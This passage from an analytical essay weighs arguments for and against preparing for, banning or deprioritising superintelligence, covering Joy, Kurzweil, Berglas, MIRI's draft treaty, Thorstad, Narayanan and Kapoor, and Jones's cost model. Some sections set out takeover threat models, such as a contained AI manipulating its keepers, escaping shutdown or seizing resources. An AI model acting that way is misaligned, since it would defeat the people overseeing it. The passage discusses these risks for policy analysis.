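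Joy considered preparing by building shields, but rejected the idea. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system for the living world, made of tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that it might attack the living world, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body. He concluded that shields against these technologies would not be ready in time, and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as having none.

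Joy's alternative was "relinquishment": giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The government had realised that these weapons took great effort to create but that others could then copy them easily. Joy admitted that checking compliance would be much harder for technologies with large commercial markets, and that inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

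Some of his forecasts were poor. He thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, and nobody has built one of the kind he feared. He also thought intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, which looks less far-fetched now than it did then. The record gives some support to his critics, since a ban on everything that worried him would have stopped much research to prevent at least one danger that did not appear when he expected.

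Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy in October with *Promise and Peril*. He agreed that the dangers were real and said he had often defended Joy against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed about how much to give up. He argued that banning a whole field would drive it underground and leave the expertise to terrorists and others with fewer scruples. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

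He also used computer viruses as a test case. People had once feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences had developed alongside them, and he put the damage at less than 0.1 per cent of the benefit from computers. The comparison fails on the two points that matter most to opponents, because virus writers were no cleverer than the people who fought them, and a successful virus left those people alive to improve their defences. His case for narrow bans has held up better, and most opponents today want to forbid superintelligence but keep much of the rest of AI.

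Anthony Berglas, a software engineer, proposed a cruder ban, on faster computer chips. His *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008) argued that nobody could police the software, because once the techniques were nearly ready, a small team of programmers anywhere could finish an intelligent machine. Advanced chips need huge investments and many specialists, so he thought governments could outlaw faster ones and deny any AI the computing power it needed. He compared this to controlling nuclear weapons, which relies mostly on restricting the fuel because a bomb is fairly easy to make for anyone who has it. Because existing computers might already be powerful enough, he also wanted to destroy some of them and go back to machines about as powerful as those of 1990. He expected all this to delay humanity's end by a few decades or centuries.

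Berglas argues that we can't rely on switching a dangerous machine off. Nobody can switch off a computer that belongs to another company or government, and criminals already run networks of hijacked computers that are very hard to shut down. If the first developers kept their machine in a locked room, it would learn to manipulate them, or a less careful team would build another. His argument that such a machine would want to dominate the world is less convincing. He argues from evolution that the AI that is good at domination will dominate, but this doesn't show that anyone will build such an AI. His better argument is that control over resources helps with almost any goal, including harmless ones.

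In 2012 the proposal still seemed eccentric. Yampolskiy (2012), in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, thought it might be useful mainly for its shock value and doubted that anyone could enforce such laws unless all of society lived like the Amish. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was then known for a different approach, "Friendly AI", which meant designing the first superintelligence to look after human interests so that it could stop any hostile ones from emerging. Berglas dismissed that as wishful thinking.

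Yudkowsky has since become one of the most prominent opponents. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Scher and colleagues summarise it, the book argues that building a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, would lead to human extinction. This claim is much stronger than Joy's, which was that extinction was likely or even just possible. But it is conditional, since better techniques and understanding could in principle make superintelligence safe to build. In practice it supports a long halt, because nobody knows how long those advances would take.

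### What opponents ask for

The most widely supported demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a papal adviser on AI among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety later reported over 50,000 signatures.

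The signatories disagree about what they signed. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a demand for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause that campaigners sought in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On Russell's reading, developers could end the prohibition by showing that their systems are safe, though the public would also have to agree. The text doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how much public support is enough, or how to stop a country that refuses.

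MIRI answers many of those questions in a draft agreement of fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. The two would initially form its executive council, which would decide unanimously, so either could block a decision. Members would promise not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their territory do so.

To make that enforceable, the draft limits the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model. Training with more than 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring, and training with more than 10^24 would be illegal. Further training of an existing model would be illegal with more than 10^23 operations. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4, so the draft would limit any new model to less than a tenth of the operations used to train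 GPT-4. People could keep using existing models.

Members would also have to gather AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A well-funded university laboratory might own roughly that much computing power. MIRI, like Berglas, focuses on hardware because very few companies can make advanced chips, but unlike him it would let existing chips keep running under supervision.

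A limit on computing power would not be enough by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, developers could get from 10^24 operations what had previously taken

10^24 × 3^5 ≈ 2.4 × 10^26

or about 240 times as many. Eventually ordinary home computers would become dangerous. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, in the way that governments restrict research on nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues say that banning research is normally a bad idea, and that they are not excited about it.

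Members could punish violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. A country would have to give a year's notice before leaving, during which the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. The halt might last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include strong controls against misuse and a record, over several years, of solving alignment problems.

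Scher and colleagues reject waiting for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. They acknowledge that under their plan the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. They think the risk of such abuse is smaller than under the present course, which might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

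Whether these terms are excessive depends largely on the futility premise. If people could contain a failed superintelligence, they could set the limits much closer to the suspected danger and correct them after a mistake. Otherwise, it makes sense to stop far short of the danger. MIRI accepts that neither government is currently worried enough to agree. It wants a text ready for when leaders change their minds, which is itself a form of emergency planning, though for a political emergency.

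Employees of the leading AI companies made a much milder request in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

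The letter's signatories begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better. They warn that automated AI research might push capabilities beyond people's ability to understand or control them, and that society may need the option to gain time. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. The world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to the letter (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

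They do not ask anyone to use those tools yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorses the letter and stresses that it asks for preparation to coordinate, with no change of pace now. In the fire example, the employees want someone to install a shut-off valve, the Statement's supporters want the gas turned off, and MIRI has drafted the regulations for turning it off. Many of the employees are building the systems that the others want to forbid. Still, a treaty like MIRI's would need ways to verify what other countries are doing, and research on pacing could help provide them. So people who want a ban have a reason to support the letter, even if they think it asks for far too little.

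### The argument from consent

Some people would still oppose the singularity even if everyone agreed that it could not cause human extinction. A superintelligence could change how people work, govern themselves and understand their place in the world, and a few companies are trying to build one without asking the people who would have to live with it. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, says in Hardin's announcement, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK."

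This is why the Statement requires public support as well as safety. If scientists proved that superintelligence was perfectly controllable, the safety argument for a ban would no longer apply, but the consent argument would still support a ban until the public agreed to building it. The consent argument also doesn't depend on the futility premise, because even if retraining and income support made the change easier to bear, they would not give anyone a say in whether it happened.

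Joy also worried that such a change might come gradually. He quoted a passage he had found in a book by Kurzweil, which predicted that people might drift into depending on machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy was disturbed to learn that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people, but he thought the reasoning had some merit. If control passes to machines through thousands of small, convenient steps, the public may never be asked to decide.

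The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present course of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll doesn't show that, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want superintelligence soon, under regulation. The 64% figure is better evidence of what people want, and it is a clear majority, but it comes from one country and from an organisation that campaigns on the issue.

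A harder problem for the consent argument is that societies have rarely asked for consent before adopting a technology. Nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet. Opponents can answer that people had decades to adapt to and regulate those technologies, but might never be able to reverse the creation of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to ask first, but a ban also affects people who have not agreed to it, including patients who might have lived if the technology had come sooner. The consent argument is therefore a strong reason to let the public decide, but a weaker reason to assume that people would reject the technology.

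### The benefits forgone

The strongest objection to opposing the singularity concerns those patients. Kurzweil asked whether anyone should tell millions of people with cancer that research on their treatments had to stop because someone might misuse it. He also pointed out that most people before modern times lived short, poor and disease-filled lives, and that many still do. A superintelligence might cure diseases that human researchers would take a century to understand. Every year of delay would then lead to certain deaths in order to avoid an extinction that might not happen.

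A rough calculation shows how much depends on the size of the benefits. Suppose that a superintelligence would save *L* lives a year, and that a ban delays it by *T* years but lowers the probability of extinction by *d*. With *N* people alive, the ban saves lives on average if

*d* × *N* > *L* × *T*

If a superintelligence would save a million lives a year, delaying it by ten years would mean 10 million more deaths. In a population of 8 billion, the delay is worth it if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. But about 60 million people die each year from all causes. If a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths, the same delay would mean 600 million more deaths and would have to cut the risk by more than 7.5 points. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% and thinks a ban would halve it should therefore accept the delay in the first case and refuse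 it in the second. This calculation includes only people alive today and assumes the superintelligence would otherwise arrive immediately.

The objection is strongest for people who, like Kurzweil, expect something close to immortality. Joy answered that nobody should pursue near-immortality without counting the added risk of extinction, and that other utopias are worth wanting too. This is a fair point about values, but it is little comfort to someone who is dying.

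Opponents mainly reply that most of the benefits don't require a superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) argues that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, all at or above the level of the best humans. A system that lacks one of these, such as a program that designs drugs but can't act on its own, could still be extremely useful. Several signatories of the Statement make a similar argument and want AI tools for medicine, energy and education. MIRI's draft explicitly permits narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars, and would let inspectors authorise special medical training runs.

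This answers part of the objection. If narrow tools could save most of the lives that a superintelligence would, *L* in the calculation shrinks to the lives that only a superintelligence could save, and the case for delay becomes much stronger. But nobody knows how many lives that is. Kurzweil warned in 2000 that the benefits and dangers of technology are deeply entangled. In AI, for example, a better method for training a medical system may also improve a general one. MIRI would restrict such methods, so some medical progress would be lost. And a delay helps only if people use it to learn how to make superintelligence safer. If they didn't learn this in the ten years, *d* would be zero, and the ban would have caused deaths without any benefit.

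## The case for giving it no special priority

People who want to prepare for the singularity and people who want to forbid it agree that it deserves special attention. Others would neither write special plans for it nor campaign against it. Some of them think it is too implausible to plan around, some think AI is an ordinary technology that calls for ordinary safeguards, and some object that attention to a remote catastrophe diverts money, talent and concern from people AI is harming now. Each of these reasons could be right even if the others are wrong.

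### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence but doubts that an intelligence explosion would follow. Advocates expect such an explosion to make machines perhaps hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people and give them control over what happens to humanity.

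Exponential growth, in which a quantity doubles at regular intervals, is often too slow for a singularity. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and intelligence reaches infinity on a definite date. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

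Accelerating growth doesn't usually last. A 1960 model fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and predicted that it would be infinite by 2026. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and its growth has slowed. Thorstad thinks a claim as unusual as the singularity hypothesis needs very strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect AI's growth to slow as well.

One argument against giving the singularity special priority is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easiest ones first. US regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip capacity doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but keeping up that pace took eighteen times as much research effort at the end of that period as at the start. AI researchers would face the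 same difficulty.

Bostrom drew the opposite lesson from chips, using this formula:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit of improvement. Once AI does the designing, optimisation power grows with the AI's intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, and recalcitrance must fall for growth to be hyperbolic. Because chips had improved exponentially with roughly constant effort, Bostrom inferred that recalcitrance would fall. Thorstad replies that the effort put into improving chips rose eighteenfold.

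He is right, but the correction matters less than it seems. Capacity doubled every two years for 43 years, which is more than 21 doublings and an increase of about 3 million times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers could become more numerous as chips improve, because better chips can run more copies of them. If their total effort doubled even once for every two doublings of capacity, it would outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and progress would accelerate.

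Thorstad's case therefore depends heavily on his other reasons. If a process has ten equal steps and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the whole process becomes only ten times faster, because the remaining step takes as long as before. Fitting a year of AI progress into a month would require a twelvefold speedup. Building chip factories and power stations could easily be the slow step. There are also physical limits, since the transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

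He also argues that intelligence grows far more slowly than computing power. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady gains in performance. This is his best answer to the calculation above, because it suggests that better chips might add little research ability. But whether a gain looks steady or exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, every 400 rating points multiply the expected odds of winning by about ten, so a steady gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Intelligence has no agreed scale that could settle the matter.

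In September 2026, the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Two months later, METR found that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Mainly because of this finding, the *AI 2027* forecasters, who published a scenario of very fast AI progress, now think a superhuman AI researcher is most likely to arrive in 2027, according to Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026).

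Thorstad had already answered a similar argument. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the singularity hypothesis by pointing out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than most people, yet he produced a computer and most people produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replied that one early success can't show that growth will continue through many rounds of self-improvement, after the easy discoveries have been made. One fast year at Anthropic can't show that either. But Thorstad also wrote that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", and by late 2026 that was hard to maintain.

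Even without an intelligence explosion, superintelligence could arrive slowly. Noah Smith, the blogger who published Naam's article, expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion. Thorstad accepts that some arguments for catastrophe don't depend on an explosion, but says they need more support. If AI improves slowly, people have more time to react, and one system is less likely to get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. Advocates would also have to show that less powerful AI could destroy humanity. Thorstad thinks even all existing nuclear weapons probably couldn't do that.

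He adds that if the danger is distant, safety research on today's systems may be useless for later ones, and future generations will be richer and better informed. These are good reasons to postpone work that depends on the details of the technology, but weaker reasons to postpone treaties or institutions that take decades to build. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, that some theorists think a catastrophe unlikely but still want to study and reduce the danger. Doubt about the singularity justifies giving it no priority only if the remaining probability is too small to matter.

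### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that they are not AI sceptics and are glad that people research existential threats.

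They separate inventing new AI methods from developing useful products and from spreading those products through the economy, and each stage has its own speed limits. Electric generators brought little visible gain in productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes can kill people. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

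A sudden advance in a laboratory would not remove these limits, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the economic effects would still be gradual. That is good evidence against everyone losing their job in one year. It is less relevant to an AI system that escapes human control, because such a system wouldn't need customers or a redesigned factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to that danger by arguing that intelligence matters less than power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people became powerful mainly by using tools and that AI is another tool, so the right comparison is between AI and people using AI. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections and similar events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Opponents of the singularity mostly assume that a highly capable system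 will gain power, so they ask how to give it safe aims. Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in that approach and want to stop AI from gaining power in the first place. Operators can audit systems, restrict their access, make their actions reversible and install circuit breakers that halt them when something goes wrong.

Where harm gets through anyway, they rely on resilience. They list several kinds of measures that would help whatever happens to AI:

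- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building technical expertise in government and funding research on AI risks
- setting up early warning systems, reports of accidents and protection for whistleblowers

Anyone preparing for the singularity could support all of these, and most would pass Rubin's test of being worth having even if the danger proved imaginary. The overlap doesn't extend to measures such as releasing models openly, encouraging competition and dividing authority among several regulators. These would spread control over AI, and so protect people against companies or governments that abuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these measures might also make a superintelligence harder to control. They still cautiously recommend them, while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently from what the two men expect.

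So governments can't avoid the disagreement by adopting everyone's preferred measures. A ban or strict licensing would concentrate AI in a few hands, and if AI is a normal technology, that concentration is a serious danger. Many services would depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject making the choice by multiplying each harm by its probability, because they think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probabilities.

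The sociologist Steve Fuller defended recovery over prevention in a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He compared existential risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that the possibility of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God, however doubtful His existence. Fuller thought that people lack the power to build something that would kill everyone and are strong enough to recover from their mistakes.

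Fuller preferred the approach of Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who asked during the Cold War how to rebuild after a nuclear war had killed a quarter or half of the world's population. He wanted societies to invest in things that people can easily repair or replace, rather than in things built to withstand every foreseeable stress. He expected such inventions to improve ordinary life even if the disaster never came. His argument supports preparing to recover from any disaster, rather than preparing for the singularity in particular. But opponents deny that humanity would recover, and Fuller asserts that it would without showing it.

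### How the normal-technology view has changed

People often took "normal" to mean unimportant. In September, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they did not mean AI is mundane or predictable. They also explained why they found it hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

Kapoor and Narayanan clarified their position more substantially in May 2026, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) had asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its effects on jobs had been slow, but thought its risks could appear suddenly and surprise even the developers, which would justify extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan agree that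 misuse can spread quickly, because a criminal attacking a hospital doesn't need anyone's approval to use AI, while the hospital may need years to adopt it.

They still prefer resilience. They call an intervention extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies rather than the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs. MIRI's draft treaty clearly has at least the first two. They also think restrictions would gain little time, because openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather help schools, hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials.

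They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later governments removed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example supports their warning that governments can misjudge a new technology, but it is weak evidence about systems that might act on their own, because encryption never could.

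Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge a weakness in their own plan. Resilience requires legislators, agencies, companies and local services to work together, and they call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can do much of it alone. Their assessment is in tension with Narayanan's claim, in slides for a talk in *AI as Normal Technology*, that "we're on track" in preparing for catastrophic risks. If ordinary policymaking doesn't deliver ordinary safeguards, giving the singularity no special priority could leave people with neither those safeguards nor special protection against it.

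In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI improving itself. The original essay had rejected scenarios of very fast takeoff and so did not discuss what lay beyond them. In the keynote, Narayanan said that people should take self-improvement seriously, though he was not very worried about it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In August he and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* describes as early evidence from two case studies.

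That condition makes the view easier to defend but less useful for deciding whether to prepare, because the condition excludes the kind of break with the past that the singularity would be. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rightly objects that gradual effects at first would not show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A government could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about the next few years and still want a plan for when they stop being right. Their advice to be ready to change course is already a small version of such a plan, since somebody has to decide in advance what evidence would justify the change.

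### Whether remote dangers crowd out present ones

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, bias, job losses, inequality and mass surveillance matter far more than catastrophes. They don't conclude that governments should leave AI alone. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that their objections to drastic measures don't apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

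Other critics say that talk of catastrophe is itself harmful. Thorstad quotes a panel of AI researchers who regretted a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research" while overlooking nearer problems. He names bias and labour market disruption as better-evidenced concerns, and in the Into AI Safety interview *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* he adds poverty, disease and the rise of authoritarianism. A critic writing for Flux asks why the people who profit from AI lead the calls to worry about extinction, and suggests that warning of a hypothetical threat takes "far less sacrifice" than dealing with the harm their products do now. That may explain some companies' behaviour, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false.

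The objection assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered the experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data. Some participants read headlines that warned of a catastrophe, while others read about present harms or the benefits of AI. The warnings made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Participants consistently worried more about bias, misinformation and job losses than about extinction.

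This is good evidence that the two concerns don't compete in people's minds, at least in the short term. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, another LessWrong post, goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't prove that much, because reading a few headlines is different from years of news coverage. People can also tell a survey that both things worry them without giving anything up, but a minister with £50 million for AI research who spends more on one concern has less left for the other.

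Extinction warnings may also hold the public's attention less than critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that campaign or advise on public issues, argue that messages about existential risk have not led to sustained public action, partly because people are reluctant to think about death and struggle to grasp exponential growth. They find that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, warnings about remote dangers are unlikely to distract the public from present ones.

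Philanthropy is a more likely place for such a trade-off. Thorstad says that the singularity hypothesis influenced effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, and helped to shift donations from global health and development towards preventing existential catastrophes. He doesn't say how much money moved. If he is right, the people who lost help were mainly poor and sick people rather than victims of biased algorithms. Whether the shift was a mistake depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the donations reduce the risk.

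The critics also find some support in research priorities. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models could do and pays too little attention to how attackers actually use them. But this doesn't show that the money spent on safety research would otherwise have gone to reducing present harms. Companies might have spent it on making their models more powerful.

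Lawmaking gives the objection less support. Legislators dealt with both kinds of danger in the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring and places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. In the United States, people on both sides of the argument support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that this support had not yet led to concrete federal action. They blame slow and cumbersome government, which would have delayed these measures even without any discussion of superintelligence.

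## How much a small chance of catastrophe is worth

Someone who thinks superintelligence will probably never kill anyone might still put the chance that it will at 1%. Governments often face dangers of uncertain probability, such as bad roads and polluted air. To decide how much to spend on them, they typically compare the cost of a measure with how much it would reduce the expected loss. When the harm is death, they have to assign a monetary value to lives to make this comparison.

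### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a government considers worth spending to prevent one expected death. Governments derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove that risk. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be $10 million.

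Economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk of death by asking them or watching what they do. US agencies rely mainly on the extra wages that employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

*How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, from the economics newsletter Platypus Economics, illustrates the method with airbags, which American law has required in new cars since the 1990s and which add several hundred dollars to the price. If a life is valued at $10 million, an airbag that reduces its owner's chance of dying by 1 in 10,000 is worth $1,000. If it costs $500, the law makes sense, even though nearly all airbags will never save anyone.

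The method has limits when the danger is human extinction. It relies on preferences people reveal about risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the results don't simply scale up to much larger risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 0.01% risk may not have $1 million to pay to avoid a 10% risk. The method also leaves out losses beyond the individual lives, such as everything later generations might have done.

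### Jones's model

Charles Jones, an expert on economic growth at Stanford, applied this reasoning to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He wrote the paper before taking leave to work at Anthropic.

Jones starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans and led people to cut back their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of its GDP. Many experts think that AI carries at least as large a risk of death over the next decade, so spending a similar amount to reduce that risk might be reasonable. Jones doesn't want to rely on the analogy, and he says there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. The comparison also counts only the people who died despite the precautions and leaves out the deaths that the precautions prevented.

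His second argument uses the value of a statistical life directly. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of American GDP per person, about $85,000. But the $100,000 pays for the rest of a person's life, so it makes sense to spread it over the years before the danger arrives. That comes to roughly 6% of GDP a year over twenty years, or 12% over ten. These figures are upper limits, because they assume the money removes the entire risk.

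The model deals with the case where it doesn't. People divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. If *s* is the share of income that they should spend on reducing the risk, then

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *e* × *p* × *v*

where *p* is the risk and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. With lives at $10 million and consumption at $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. The remaining term, *e*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tries an *e* of 0.01 and a risk of 1%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

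Nobody has measured *e*, and it changes as spending rises, so the full model needs an assumption about what money can achieve. In the baseline case, half of the risk can't be removed at any price, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. So about $29 trillion would reduce a 1% risk to 0.75%. Jones chose these numbers without evidence from real programmes, and he varies them to see how much they matter:

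| Assumption changed from the baseline | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| None (1% risk, $10 million a life, ten years) | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk can be removed | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| $5 million a life | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different combinations of assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in one third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the other assumptions stay at their baseline values, a risk of 0.1% is too small to justify any spending.

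These shares look too high, even on Jones's own figures. In the baseline case, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 a person. But 15.8% of $56,000 for ten years is about $88,000, so people would pay far more than the reduction is worth. The recommended share is also higher than the 12% a year that Jones's simpler argument would justify for removing the whole risk.

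The likely cause is a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft, which measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as if it cost only one year's worth. When both are measured in years, the best level of spending in the baseline model is zero at a 1% risk, and rises above zero only when the risk passes about 2.4%. At a 10% risk it is 15.8% of GDP a year, the figure the draft gives for a 1% risk. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones repeats that spending at least 1% of GDP a year makes sense in most of the cases he considers.

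Even after the correction, a 1% risk may be worth spending money on, depending on how much the spending reduces it. The baseline assumption is pessimistic, since it takes $29 trillion to remove a quarter of the risk. If some cheap measures work much better than that, they can be worth funding even when the probability of catastrophe is low. Jones's percentages hold up less well than the general point he made to Stanford GSB (2026), his university's business school, that people don't have to think the probability of disaster is 90% before they want to do something about it.

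Joshua Gans, an economist who heard Jones present the paper at a conference, doubts that any such budget addresses the problem. He thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow AI dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable economically. If he is right that slowing AI is the only known way, reducing the risk means giving up growth and medicine, which could be worth much more than a research budget. Gans also argues that a superintelligence would kill people only if they threatened it, which they would have no reason to do while it was useful. This argument is less persuasive, because a system could also harm people by competing with them for resources.

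Gans also reports a much lower value for a life, about $750,000, which Judy Chevalier, another economist at the conference, inferred from what society spends on protection against asteroids. At that value, any measure against catastrophe would have to be expected to save about thirteen times as many lives to justify the same spending. But low spending on asteroids may only show that governments neglect remote dangers, in which case it is a poor guide to how much they should spend on another one.

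### The case without future generations

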